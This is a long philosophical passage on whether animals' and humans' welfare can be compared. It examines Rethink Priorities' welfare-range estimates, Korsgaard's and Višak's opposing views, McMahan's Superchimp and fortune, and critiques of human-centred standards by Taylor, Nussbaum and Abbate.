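In *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, Browning (2023) illustrates the problem with Paddy and Sneezy, two otters she used to work with. Suppose each gets some yabbies, a kind of Australian crayfish, and we combine each otter's calls and changes in heart rate into one score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy scores 100. Paddy may enjoy her yabbies more, or Sneezy may enjoy his just as much but be less excitable. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

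Browning compares this to having one temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit without the formula for converting them. We may know where each otter is on its own scale, but not how many of Sneezy's units equal one of Paddy's. She thinks we can at least assume that positive and negative mean the same thing on both scales, because an animal that approached what it hated and fled what it loved wouldn't survive long.

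To get any further, we need to assume that the otters are alike in some respect. We could assume that they have the same range of feelings. If Paddy's score never went above 400 and Sneezy's never went above 200, each would be halfway to its maximum, and they would be enjoying their yabbies equally. Or we could assume that the same feeling produces the same response in both otters, in which case Paddy is enjoying hers more. Browning thinks that similar brains and bodies or a shared evolutionary history can sometimes justify such assumptions, so they are safest within a species.

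We can't use the first assumption to find out whether two species have the same capacity for welfare, because it presupposes the answer. That leaves the second, which is hardest to defend when species differ a lot. Even rats and mice can behave the same way for different reasons. Urinating in a new place is a sign of fear in rats, but mice do it to mark their territory.

Dung explains why studying animals' choices doesn't tell us how strongly one animal feels compared with another. We can find out how much cold a rat will put up with to reach a toy, and so how much it values the toy relative to warmth. But if all of one rat's feelings were three times as strong as another's, the two would make exactly the same choices. Choices only show how strong an animal's preferences are relative to each other.

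Two animals' welfare is easier to compare when one is suffering and the other is content. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2023) contrasts a sow that can't reach her piglets with a healthy chicken pecking at corn. The sow's experience is probably bad and the chicken's good, so the chicken is doing better, no matter how wide their ranges of pleasure and pain are. It is harder to compare two animals that are both suffering, such as a pig whose tail a farmer has just cut off and a hen that hasn't eaten for eight hours, or two that are both content.

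Brain measurements may eventually help us compare pain across species. In people, the strength of gamma oscillations, a fast rhythm of brain activity, varies with how much pain they report. Researchers have found similar patterns in mice and rats. But we don't yet know whether the same reading in a person and a rat means the same amount of pain.

### Estimating welfare ranges

We could rely on judgement instead of measurement. Kagan says he wouldn't give up a day as a person for an extra lifetime as a fly. Since a human life lasts more than 28,000 days, he concludes that a fly's life contains less than one ten-thousandth of the welfare in a person's. Such a choice may reflect only the chooser's tastes, as with Singer's horse. Rethink Priorities points out that someone might trade a year of her life for a sparrow's just because she wants to fly.

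The group instead breaks the question into parts that scientists can investigate. Its method has six steps.

1. Choose a theory of welfare. Rethink Priorities assumes hedonism, so a welfare range depends on how intense a creature's best and worst feelings can be.
2. Make assumptions about what feelings are for, such as representing what is good or bad for the animal, helping it decide between options and helping it learn.
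3. List proxies, which are traits that might indicate how well developed these functions are. The group used more than 100, covering complex thought, decision-making and emotion.
4. Search the scientific literature for each trait in each species, and record whether the species probably has it, probably lacks it or is an unknown.
5. Turn the results into a welfare range relative to humans, using several models that treat the proxies differently, and run simulations to see how uncertain the answer is.
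6. Adjust the range for the animal's possible rate of experience and for the probability that it feels anything at all.

Suppose a simulation scores animals by how many of three traits they have. Humans have all three, while a fish has a 90% chance of having the first, a 50% chance of having the second and a 20% chance of having the third. Each run draws the fish's traits at random using these chances. In one run the fish might have the first two traits and get two-thirds of the human score, and in another it might have only the first and get one-third. Over thousands of runs, the fish's average will be about 0.53 of the human score, and the spread of its scores shows how uncertain we should be, given the model. In the version of the method in *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons*, a panel of experts also decides how much weight each trait should get.

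Rethink Priorities published estimates for eleven farmed species. In the table, which gives eight of them, the human range is 1.

| Species | Median | Interval (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
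| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

A range of 0.5 would mean, roughly, that an animal's best and worst experiences are half as intense as a human's. The human "best" here means the average welfare of an average person in full health, presumably well below the greatest pleasure a person could feel.

The intervals are so wide that the top figure for pigs is about 200 times the bottom one. The bottom figure, the 5th percentile, is low because one of the models bases welfare ranges on the number of neurons. Without that model, it rises from 0.005 to 0.20. The top figure comes from a model called Undiluted Experiences, which is based on the idea that simpler minds may feel things more intensely because they have less to dilute their feelings. The final numbers therefore don't settle whether thinking deepens or dulls feelings.

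Rethink Priorities left out some models, including the Equality Model, on which every species has the same range. It excluded that one because critics could accuse the group of biasing the results in favour of animals. That may be sensible, but the estimates therefore give no weight to Višak's view and can't count as evidence against it. The group thinks that rejecting hedonism might reduce its figures for animals by about two-thirds.

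The last adjustment, multiplying by the probability of sentience, also makes the table easy to misread. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives a median estimate of about 42% for the chance that bees are sentient, with an interval from about 4% to 90%. If a sentient bee had a welfare range of 0.2 and the chance that bees are sentient were 40%, the adjusted figure would be 0.08. That figure may help a charity decide how to spend its money, but no bee would have a welfare range of 0.08, because each would have a range of either 0.2 or zero. To find out how good a bee's life could be if it feels anything, we need the figure before this adjustment.

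When Rethink Priorities sets doubts about sentience aside, its conclusions are closer to the equality view than the table suggests. Assuming hedonism, it gives a 65% chance that humans, pigs, chickens, carp and salmon all have ranges within a factor of ten of one another. It gives a 70% chance that none of the four nonhuman animals has a range more than double another's, although the median for pigs in the table is about nine times the median for salmon. It suspects that fish score low largely because researchers have studied them less. The method counts an unknown trait against the animal, so a species can score low for lack of research. Few studies show that an animal *lacks* a trait, and Rethink Priorities notes that emotional traits are among those we know least about.

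The group admits that some results are hard to believe, including that bees have a larger range than salmon. It kept this result because the two intervals overlap a lot and it had no principled way to correct the scores. It also treats each trait as either present or absent, even when animals have it to very different degrees. Chickens and humans both care for their young, for example, but the group couldn't find a way to score the difference without biasing the scores towards humans.

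A more basic difficulty is that many of the proxies are cognitive abilities, and most models of this kind give an animal a higher score for having more of them. The estimates therefore can't independently show that cleverer animals feel more, because the models largely assume it. They can still help someone who accepts that assumption estimate how large the differences might be.

Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears take a simpler approach, using a formula to estimate a species' well-being potential, which we can combine with a judgement of how well an animal is doing for its kind. Such a formula needs a measurable input, and the number of neurons is an obvious candidate. Suppose an animal has a thousandth as many neurons as a human. If potential is proportional to the number of neurons, the animal's potential is 0.001 of ours. If it is proportional to the square root, the animal's potential is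 about 0.03 of ours. If neurons make no difference, the animal's potential is equal to ours, as Višak believes.

The main assumption is much easier to see in a formula like this than in a hundred proxies. But we can't choose between versions of the formula by counting neurons more carefully, and the results differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Rethink Priorities rejects neuron counts as the only proxy but keeps them as one model among several.

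Fischer's book about the project, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, describes the results as tentative and as a proof of concept. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, published in June 2026, praises the project but argues that many effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) are too confident in its ranges. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* reports that Fischer, as its author understands him, doesn't think the method works for silkworms or anything simpler, even though the published table includes silkworms. Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders and says it could discard bad proxies if it had an independent way to check the results, but no such check exists at present.

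## Whether a good life is relative to the creature who lives it

Rethink Priorities puts every animal on a scale where the human welfare range is 1, which assumes that a bee's welfare and a person's can be measured in the same units. The two main opponents of the difference view disagree about that assumption. Korsgaard, in *Précis of fellow creatures*, a summary of her book about what we owe to animals, argues that it makes no sense to say that our lives are better than other animals' lives. Višak thinks such comparisons make sense, and that a fulfilled mouse is as well off as a fulfilled human.

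These views are easy to confuse because both start from the idea that what is good for a creature depends on what the creature is like. Hay, for example, is good for a horse but no use to a cat. But they can't both be true, because if there is no common standard for comparing a mouse's life with a human's, the human is neither better off than the mouse nor equally well off.

### Good for whom

Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, describes value as "tethered", meaning that anything good has to be good for some creature. This doesn't make value a matter of opinion. Everyone might have reason to want a dog's pain to stop, but only because that would be good for the dog.

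She bases this on an account of where value comes from. A whetstone is good for a knife because it helps the knife cut, which is what knives are for. Aristotle thought living things also have a function, which is to keep themselves alive and produce others like themselves, so rain is good for a plant in the same sense. Knives and plants have no point of view, but an animal perceives the world and acts on what it perceives. To survive this way, it has to find helpful things attractive and harmful things unpleasant. It therefore pursues what is good for it as an end. Korsgaard concludes that final goods, the things worth having for their own sake, came into the world with animals.

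One objection to the idea that an animal's function is to keep itself going is that organisms evolved and have no purposes. Most animals' bodies also age and fail, which would be odd if they had this function. Korsgaard answers that the function exists only from the animal's own point of view. Ageing may be useful to the species, but an animal isn't disposed to seek it out or enjoy it, so it isn't part of that animal's good.

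People usually argue that our lives are better than animals' because ours contain art, music and scientific understanding. Korsgaard replies that what is good for a creature is relative to its nature. Music isn't good for an animal that can't appreciate it, so the animal's life is no worse without it. She would presumably also say that a solitary tiger's life is no worse without friendship. Kagan can't answer her by pointing out how valuable music is to us, because she agrees that it is good for us.

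Tethering alone doesn't rule out comparing a human's life with a dog's. Every headache is somebody's headache, but Ann's migraine may still be worse for Ann than Ben's mild headache is for Ben. This comparison is consistent with tethering because it specifies whom each headache is bad for. Korsgaard says that her view prevents us from ranking two states of affairs when the goods in them fall to different creatures. So we can't say that curing Ann would be better, full stop, than curing Ben, but whether Ann is suffering more is a separate question.

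Her idea that a creature's nature sets the standard for its good gives better support to the incomparability view. A perfect game of ten-pin bowling scores 300, and a perfect routine in gymnastics used to score 10, but the bowler hasn't beaten the gymnast, and they haven't tied either. Similarly, if a dog's life and a woman's life are each good by a standard that applies only to that kind of creature, perhaps neither life is better than the other and they aren't equally good either.

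The philosopher Wayne Sumner, whom Višak quotes, says that he applies exactly the same concept of welfare to his cat as to his friends. That may be right, but the same concept can apply to both without a shared scale, just as bowling and gymnastics both have perfect scores but are scored on different scales.

Pleasure is harder for Korsgaard to fit into this picture, because a dog's pleasure and a woman's seem to be the same sort of thing. She thinks pleasure is a way of perceiving what is good, rather than the good itself, and that enjoying the right things is also part of functioning well. Animals can get this wrong, as people do when they crave more salt and fat than is good for them. A hedonist will reject this account, and so has little reason to accept incomparability. Even on Korsgaard's theory, pleasure is part of the good for both the dog and the woman, so that part of their lives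 might be comparable.

### More and less unified selves

Korsgaard also concedes that having a self is a matter of degree, which fits awkwardly with her view that lives can't be compared. An animal has a more unified self when what happens to it at one time changes how it sees the world at another. A dog whose owner often beats it becomes fearful, even if it can't remember any particular beating. The more an animal's experiences build on one another like this, the more sense it makes to say that it has a good or bad life, and not just good and bad moments.

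She suggests that something can matter to you only to the extent that you are a unified self. If an animal's experiences are mostly disconnected, death may matter less to it, because it has less of a self to lose. Its pains may matter less too, though she is less sure about that. In a footnote, she says she is ambivalent about the whole conclusion.

To say that death matters less to a hen than to a person, we have to compare how much it matters to each. If we can do that for death, we can presumably do it for other evils, and for goods. Korsgaard herself writes that some things may be both better and worse for animals with more substantial selves, which sounds like a wider welfare range, and so like the difference view.

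Korsgaard still has some room to resist. We can tell that a storm did more damage to one house than to another without knowing which house is better. We might also be able to compare how much an event matters to two creatures without being able to compare their whole lives. And ranking selves by their unity need not mean ranking them by intelligence. She points out that nobody is sure which cognitive powers are relevant, and that we don't think the fate of cleverer people matters more.

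### Scoring how well animals meet their needs

In *Providing cross-species comparisons of animal welfare with a scientific basis*, Bracke (2006) compares four farming systems using the need scores described earlier, which run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Višak reports some of the scores behind Bracke's averages for caged hens and cows at pasture.

| Need | Hens in battery cages | Dairy cows at pasture |
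|---|---|---|
| Food | 4 | 4 |
| Water | 4 | 4 |
| Rest | 2 | 4 |
| Average over all needs | 2.16 | 3.19 |

The hens do badly on rest because they have no perch and only a wire floor.

Different species meet the same need in different ways, so Bracke looks at what a behaviour is for. Pigs root for food, hens scratch and peck, and cows graze, but all of them are foraging. A cow at pasture can forage, while a caged hen can't. A need can be more important to one species than to another. If pigs that can't root develop abnormal mouth habits, but cattle that can't graze don't, this suggests that rooting matters more to pigs than grazing does to cattle. Bracke's scores are only his opinion, and he hopes scientific findings will gradually replace such judgements.

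Višak thinks the public often compares animals in roughly this way. But averaging gives every species the same top score by design, so the method fits the equality view without supporting it.

The comparison between the hens and the cows can't help us choose between the two views, because both are likely to put the cows ahead. The cows are about 73% of the way from the worst score to the best, and the hens about 39%, so the cows are better off on the equality view. To illustrate the difference view with invented ranges, suppose a cow's welfare can range from −5 to +5 and a hen's from −2 to +2. The cows are then at about +2.3 and the hens at about −0.5. The views would disagree if, for example, a hen were 90% of the way up its range and a cow 70%. The hen would be better off on the equality view, but on the difference view, with these ranges, the cow would be better off, at +2 against the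 hen's +1.6.

### Welfare as self-fulfilment

Višak (2017), in *Cross-Species Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that the theory of welfare as self-fulfilment gives the most plausible basis for comparing welfare across species. On this theory, an individual is well off to the extent that it fulfils the self it has. A squirrel has a simpler self than a person, but it can fulfil that self completely. Višak concludes that a squirrel or dog faring as well as it can is just as well off as a human faring as well as she can.

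The equality view doesn't depend on this theory alone. According to Faria's review, Višak argues that a satisfied pig can in principle be as well off as a satisfied human, whether welfare consists in pleasure, satisfied desires, met needs or self-fulfilment. Višak adds that the view fits how pleasure evolved and the practice of animal welfare scientists, who assess things like whether animals are free from harm and can respond to challenges.

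Korsgaard could accept much of this, but not the conclusion. Suppose a mouse and a woman each have everything their selves call for. Each is then at the top of its own scale. To conclude that they are equally well off, we have to assume that the tops of the two scales are level, which we couldn't say about the bowler and the gymnast. On the self-fulfilment theory, the tops are level if welfare depends only on *how fully* a creature fulfils its self. But a defender of the difference view can say that welfare also depends on how much there is to fulfil. A woman who fulfils a self with many sides then has more welfare than a mouse that fulfils a self with few. We can't tell from the word "fulfilment" which measure is right.

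### An adult with an infant's contentment

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined an intelligent adult who suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. Other people take care of him and he is happy, but most of us think something terrible has happened to him.

The difference view explains this easily. He used to have friends, knowledge and projects, and now he has only simple comforts, so his welfare has fallen.

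On the equality view, it is harder to say what went wrong. If the injured man completely fulfils the self he has now, he seems as well off as he could ever have been. If he used to be anxious and overworked, he may even be better off. Višak could reply that he had wanted to finish his book and watch his children grow up, and that the injury frustrated those desires. That explains well why the injury was bad for him, but a hedonist can't say this, because the man doesn't feel frustrated. Or she could say that he still has an adult's self, which he can no longer fulfil. But if he was injured at twenty and is now seventy, it seems odd to measure his life by a student's ambitions.

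Korsgaard has a simpler answer. She says that a demented person is a "defective being", not a being of a different kind, because he should be able to function rationally but can't. She would presumably say the same of Nagel's patient, whose good is still that of a human being, although his injury has cut him off from most of it. A healthy baby is not defective, because infancy is a normal stage of life. But this answer depends on a norm for human beings, and some philosophers doubt that such norms determine how well off anyone is.

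### Welfare and fortune

In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan distinguishes an individual's level of welfare from its "fortune", which is whether it is well or badly off by some relevant standard. In his view, a contented dog has a fairly low level of welfare but isn't unfortunate, because it has a good life for a dog. A person with the same level of welfare would be very unfortunate. J. M. E. McTaggart thought that a long enough life as a very simple creature could be better than a human's. Unlike most people, though, he is said to have pitied his cat for being a cat, and to have left it asleep in his favourite armchair for that reason.

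Supporters of the difference view can use this distinction to reply to Višak. When we feel sorry for neither a happy mouse nor a happy human, we may be noticing only that neither is unfortunate. The human could still have much more welfare than the mouse.

Kevin Wong's defence of the difference view relies on a distinction between experiential and absolute welfare. Such a distinction might let us say that a mouse and a human experience their lives as equally good, even though the human has more absolute welfare. But we would then need to explain what the human's extra welfare consists in. A hedonist can't, because the two lives feel equally good, so the distinction would have to rely on goods other than pleasure, such as those on Kagan's list. According to Faria, Višak finds that neither Wong nor McMahan establishes the difference view.

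Most people assume that whether an individual is fortunate depends on its species. What McMahan calls the Species Norm Account compares your welfare with the higher levels that the capacities typical of your species make possible. It implies that Nagel's patient is unfortunate but a contented dog isn't. This account is better than a cruder version, on which you are unfortunate if your welfare is well below the average for your species at the time. In some periods nearly everyone's life was short and miserable, and we want to say that nearly everyone was unfortunate then, which the cruder version doesn't allow.

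McMahan's main counterexample to the Species Norm Account is an imaginary "Superchimp". Genetic engineers give a chimpanzee the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. It uses them for some years, until brain damage reduces them to those of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it then lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. The account implies that it is no more unfortunate than they are, but it seems to have suffered the same kind of misfortune as Nagel's patient.

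He then supposes that such chimpanzees breed and eventually outnumber the ordinary ones. The capacities typical of the species have changed, so the ordinary chimpanzees have become unfortunate, even though their lives may be the same as before. Someone could reply that the clever chimpanzees are a new species, but then an equally large inherited change in the other direction should also create one.

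McMahan also considers how the account applies to different ages. If we judge people by the capacities typical of human adults, all babies are badly off. If we instead compare them with others their age, we can't call mental decline in extreme old age a misfortune, because it is normal. In later work, McMahan adds that, on this account, our remote ancestors become worse off long after their deaths as evolution raises our species' norm.

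He proposes comparing an individual's welfare with what its own best capacities would allow, meaning the best capacities it has ever had or was born with the potential to develop. Suppose that an ordinary chimpanzee's capacities allow up to 12 units of welfare and the Superchimp's allowed up to 60. After the injury, the Superchimp and its neighbours are all at 10. The neighbours are close to the most they could ever have, but the Superchimp is far below what its capacities once allowed. A healthy baby isn't unfortunate, because it hasn't yet had the chance to realise its potential.

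McMahan admits that he can't say exactly what counts as potential. If eye transplants were routine, we would say that some people born blind have the potential to see. But if surgeons could add tissue to any brain, it would be strange to conclude that every mouse has the potential to think like a person and is unfortunate because it doesn't.

Višak could borrow this standard and say that *welfare*, not just fortune, is relative to an individual's own best capacities. Nagel's patient and the Superchimp would then have low welfare after their injuries, as most of us think, while a happy mouse could still be as well off as a happy human. But the Superchimp would be worse off than a neighbour with the same feelings and activities, just because it used to be cleverer. A hedonist can't accept that, and other readers may find it easier to believe about fortune than about welfare.

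### From two stages of one life to two lives

The Superchimp also suggests an argument against the incomparability view.

1. The Superchimp was better off before its injury than after it.
2. After its injury, it is exactly as well off as an ordinary contented chimpanzee, because their mental lives are exactly alike.
3. So, before its injury, it was better off than an ordinary contented chimpanzee.

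The first premise compares two stages in the life of one creature. Korsgaard can accept it, because everything it compares is good or bad for the same individual. But the conclusion compares two creatures with very different minds. If the argument works, anyone who accepts comparisons between stages of one life must also accept comparisons between different creatures' lives.

Korsgaard can reject the second premise. She might say that the Superchimp is now a defective member of its kind, so the same life is less good for it than for its neighbour. That requires her to believe that two individuals with exactly the same experiences can differ in how well their lives are going. This is consistent with the rest of her theory, because she doesn't think welfare is just a matter of experience.

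McMahan accepts a premise of this kind. He imagines that Bertrand Russell and an extremely dull man both have strokes that leave them with the contentment of a happy dog. He holds that their welfare is now the same, although Russell is more unfortunate because he has lost more.

A hedonist also has to accept the second premise but needn't accept the first, because the Superchimp may feel just as good after its injury as before. So the conclusion is hardest to avoid for those who, like McMahan, think that some goods require higher capacities, and they already believe that lives are comparable. For everyone else, comparing the stages of one life commits us to comparing different creatures only if we add a further principle, such as that individuals with the same mental life are equally well off.

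A supporter of the equality view should probably reject the first premise too, and say that the injury took away many of the Superchimp's abilities but didn't leave it worse off at any later time. This claim is easier to believe about a chimpanzee than about Nagel's patient.

### Raising or lowering your own capacities

Suppose Nora is contented and can take one of two pills. The first would reduce her capacities to a dog's, and the second would raise them far above any human's. Either way, she will certainly be as contented as a creature with her new capacities can be, and will live as long as she otherwise would. On the equality view, neither pill changes how well off she could be, so her own future welfare gives her little reason to take or refuse either. Yet most people would refuse the first pill immediately.

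The second pill helps test whether Nora would refuse the first only because she is attached to her present life. If she would happily take the second, she seems to care about more than staying as she is. McMahan finds a similar asymmetry in our attitudes. We think it would be a catastrophe to lose higher capacities and good to gain them, but we don't think it a misfortune to stay as we are.

However, Nora could presumably still love her children and finish her work after taking the second pill, but not after taking the first. A fair test would need a second pill that cut her off from her present life just as completely, perhaps by making her friends' conversation as boring to her as a toddler's babble. Many people would probably hesitate to take that pill.

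People may also want greater capacities for reasons that have little to do with how good a life those capacities make possible. McMahan imagines waking up to find that everyone else has become much cleverer overnight. You would be lonely and at a serious disadvantage, and you would feel unfortunate. But he doubts you would think your life had suddenly become a misfortune if you lived in a small colony on a distant planet and heard that this had happened on Earth. So Nora may want the second pill only to keep up with her neighbours.

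Korsgaard might say that neither pill could benefit Nora. She worries that extensively changing animals' natures doesn't benefit them, because it amounts to replacing them with other animals. If that is also true of people, the being who wakes up after either pill isn't Nora. But Korsgaard regards someone with dementia as the same human being in a defective state. So Nora would survive the first pill if it works by damaging her brain, but not the second if it works by giving her a new nature, even if the second changes her no more than the first. This difference between losses and gains needs further argument.

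### Happy insects

The equality view seems to have alarming consequences if insects have welfare. A happy fly would be as well off at any moment as a happy person, and there are far more flies than people. According to Faria, Višak considers the objection that we should then welcome climate change if it would increase the number of insects.

Višak replies that the objection depends on several assumptions we needn't accept. One is that insects are sentient, which she regards as an open question. Another is that we have reason to bring happy creatures into existence. She follows the philosopher Ralf Bader, who holds that existing can't be better or worse for an individual than never existing. If so, creating a trillion happy insects benefits none of them, and we have no reason to do it for their sake. Bader does think we have reason to avoid creating miserable creatures. Faria adds that most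 insects die young, often painfully, so a larger population would probably contain much more misery.

These replies work quite well for climate change, but not for insects that already exist. Suppose we can relieve either one person's severe pain or equally severe pain in a million sentient insects on a farm. On the equality view, the pain could be as bad for each insect as it is for the person. If we should relieve as much suffering as possible, we should help the insects.

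The difference view only postpones this problem. If a fly's life contains a ten-thousandth of the welfare in a person's, ten thousand flies' lives contain as much as one person's, and there are far more than ten thousand flies for every person. To avoid letting insects outweigh us, we could say that humans have a higher moral status, or deny that we can add up benefits to different individuals. Korsgaard takes the second option because she thinks value is tethered. But we can give either answer whether or not we accept the equality view. So the objection is mainly about how we should act on facts about welfare, and it gives us little reason to think that a happy fly must be worse off than a happy person.

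### Short lives

The equality view is about how well off creatures can be at a given time. Višak thinks that longer-lived creatures have a greater capacity for welfare over their whole lives. If a cat lives for 15 years and a woman for 80, and each gets 5 units of welfare a year, the cat gets 75 units in total and the woman gets 400.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks that we should give priority to the worst off, or make lives more equal, because they might have to give cats resources that would otherwise go to people. Višak answers that concern about cats' shorter lives would do no good, because we can't extend their natural life expectancy. Faria objects that we might one day be able to, and mentions the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's suggestion that we might then have to enhance the animals with the least capacity for welfare. Višak's answer is also only about what we should do, and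 cats are still worse off than we are even if we can do nothing for them.

Some philosophers instead measure a life against the normal lifespan of the species. On that view, a cat that lives happily to 15 need not be worse off than a woman who lives happily to 80. Višak has no obvious reason to reject this. If a mouse can be as well off as a human by fulfilling a simpler self, perhaps a cat can be as well off as a human by living out a shorter life. She could reply that time is different because we can measure it in the same units for every species, while we have no such unit for the size of a self.

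If Višak is right about duration, some species can have better lives than others because they live longer, not because they have richer minds. A giant tortoise can live for more than 150 years. If it were as happy as a person throughout, its life as a whole would be better than any human life so far.

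## Human abilities as the standard of comparison

Humans rank highest on most of the measures philosophers use to compare lives, although a tortoise can live longer than a person. Critics suspect that humans rank highest because humans designed the comparison. Mill's judges were all human, and Kagan's higher goods are mostly things that people do and enjoy.

Suppose a club of swimmers holds a contest to find the best athlete in town. The contest consists mostly of swimming races, and a swimmer wins. She may be the best athlete in town, but the runners and climbers have no reason to believe it yet.

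### Taylor and the cheetah

The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor gave the best-known version of this complaint in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981). He sets out an ethics centred on all living things, in which plants and animals have the same inherent worth as humans. Inherent worth concerns how much they count morally, not how well their lives go, but his two-step argument against human superiority applies just as well to the quality of lives.

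Taylor objects to the common claim that humans are superior because we have reason and culture, which other species lack. He points out that other species have abilities we lack, such as the cheetah's ability to run much faster than any human. If having an ability that others lack makes a species superior, cheetahs are superior too.

Taylor answers the objection that reason is more valuable than speed by asking to whom it is more valuable. Reason matters to humans because a good human life depends on it, but a cheetah's good depends on speed, and a cheetah would gain nothing from geometry. Anyone who ranks reason above speed for every creature is judging the cheetah by what is good for humans, and so assumes the point in dispute, which is whether that is a fair way to judge a cheetah.

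Taylor thinks this puts the burden of proof on those who rank humans first. In *Are Humans Superior to Animals and Plants?*, part of a later exchange with the philosopher Louis Lombardi, Taylor (1984) grants that Lombardi explains clearly how someone *could* think humans have greater worth, but finds no reason in Lombardi's arguments to believe that they do.

Even if Taylor is right, it doesn't follow that all species are equal. In *Are All Species Equal?*, Schmidtz points out that our form of life might be inferior to others, or might not be comparable to them. If species are comparable, he thinks it would be quite a coincidence for them all to be equal. He is writing about moral standing, but the same is true of welfare. Someone who dismisses the difference view as human vanity still needs an argument for the equality view.

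Schmidtz also suspects that Taylor himself begs the question when he treats reason as on a par with speed. A chimpanzee and a cheetah differ in speed by degree, but a chimpanzee can feel and a tree can't, which looks like a difference in kind. That difference is a good reason to doubt that trees have welfare, but it helps less in comparing a chimpanzee with a person, since both can feel.

James Anderson, another critic of Taylor, tries to show that Socrates is superior to a pig without ranking reason above any other capacity. According to Schmidtz, Anderson describes Socrates as "swine-plus" because he has a pig's capacities and also reason. If that were accurate, we could compare the two without asking whose standards to use. But Socrates can't find truffles by smell, so he has all the pig's capacities only if we describe them very broadly.

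The complaint that humans have rigged the comparison can mean several things. Scientists may have studied animals in ways that suit human senses, or philosophers may have drawn their list of goods from human lives. Even with good evidence and a fair list, we may give the most weight to whatever we do best.

### Evidence gathered through human eyes

In the usual test of whether an animal recognises itself, a researcher marks a part of its body that it can see only in a mirror and watches whether it touches the mark. Jones explains in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* that this measures self-awareness only through sight. Dogs rely heavily on smell, and Horowitz reported in 2017 that they pass a version of the test that uses scent. Gorillas tend to avoid looking others in the eye, which may be why some fail the mirror test.

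In The New York Review of Books in 2022, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a bias towards our nearest relatives and towards brains like ours. Birds have no neocortex, the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain, so many scientists assumed that they couldn't be very bright. But macaws and African grey parrots in a laboratory on Tenerife learned to accept a token they couldn't eat and trade it later for food they liked better, and they did as well as chimpanzees had in similar experiments.

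People can also be more suspicious of results that surprise them. Bekoff (1994), in *Cognitive Ethology and the Treatment of Non-Human Animals*, mentions imitation tasks on which mice do better than some monkeys. Some people conclude that the tasks must be flawed. Bekoff suggests that mice may need to do something that monkeys don't. He adds that it would be just as wrong to use one such test to show that mice are more intelligent than apes.

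Researchers can answer this complaint with better science. They can test each species through the senses it relies on, and they can avoid assuming that an animal lacks an ability nobody has looked for.

But better evidence may not change the overall ranking much. According to Višak, Kagan accepts that we should be open to new findings about animals but considers it "extremely unlikely" that any will make us give up the judgement that our lives are more valuable. Višak doesn't expect new findings to do this either, so their dispute depends much more on which goods are listed and how they are weighted. Evidence could matter more for comparisons between animals, such as a hen and a trout.

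Improved tests can also keep human abilities as the standard. The parrots impressed people by doing something a little like using money, which showed that they were more like us than we had thought.

### A list drawn from human lives

Nussbaum objects to this way of thinking about animals. She calls it the "So Like Us" approach and associates it with the lawyer Steven Wise, whose Nonhuman Rights Project seeks legal personhood for apes and elephants. She accepts that Wise uses the idea mainly to persuade judges, but she thinks similarity to humans can't by itself be a good reason for an ethical conclusion. In the Publishers Weekly interview *Should a Duck Have Rights?* (2022), she says we should help animals "because of them", not because they're like us.

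She also rejects the ladder of nature in her book *Justice for Animals*, according to *Nature, Toothless and Declawed* in The New Atlantis. In her essay for The New York Review of Books, she quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who compares intelligence to a bush, where each species evolves the mental powers it needs and humans aren't at the top. Many birds navigate by sensing magnetic fields, and dolphins use echoes to perceive the insides of objects as well as their outlines. One dolphin is said to have noticed that a researcher was pregnant before she had taken a test, which is how she found out.

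Abilities like these count against a single ranking of minds, but it is less clear that they are good in themselves. A magnetic sense guides a bird to its winter home, but a person can find her way with a map, and nobody thinks her life is worse because she needed it. If the bird's sense is only a means to an end, it doesn't belong on a list of intrinsic goods.

The same question arises about human abilities. Much of our reasoning, such as working out tax returns or train times, is useful only for what it gets us. Someone who puts reason on the list but leaves out echolocation has to explain why some uses of reason are good in themselves and exploring the world by sound isn't. It isn't enough for her to say that she finds philosophy rewarding, because a dolphin might also find exploring by sound rewarding.

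Nussbaum's own theory, the capabilities approach, uses a separate list of capabilities for each species. Capabilities are what a creature is actually able to do and be, and its life is unjustly thwarted if they fall below a minimum. An orca alone in a pen might be free of pain, but it can't roam the ocean or learn from its family group how to live as an orca. This is the reason not to isolate it, regardless of whether people like isolation, as some do.

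Having a separate list of goods for each species is a sensible way to decide whether an orca is getting what it needs, but it can't tell us whether the best orca life is as good as the best human one. A list theorist who wants to compare them needs one list for both. She can defend that list against the charge of bias by explaining why each item is good without mentioning that humans like it. The claim that pain is bad because of how it feels meets this standard easily, but the claim that literature is good because it deepens our understanding meets it only if she can also explain why understanding is good for whoever has it.

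### Weights that favour what humans do best

Even if everyone agreed on the list, we could still favour ourselves by giving the most weight to the items we are best at. Abbate, in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations*, finds this fault in Tom Regan's view that a human loses more satisfaction by dying than a dog does. Steve Sapontzis had argued that dogs have the same sources of satisfaction as we do. Regan replied in 2004 that rational beings have a higher kind of satisfaction, which comes from thinking impartially about moral choices.

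Abbate argues that this measure doesn't even treat humans fairly. Some psychologists believe that many women find moral satisfaction in caring for particular people rather than in applying impartial principles. If so, Regan's measure ranks their lives below those of people who reason in the way he admires. Abbate acknowledges that other studies find only small differences between the sexes. She also imagines a lifeboat that will sink unless one of five passengers goes overboard. Four are comfortable academics who have studied ethics for years. The fifth is a woman who has spent her life fighting her own oppression, which has left her angry and with no time for plays or novels. Regan's measure seems to imply that she is the one who should be thrown overboard.

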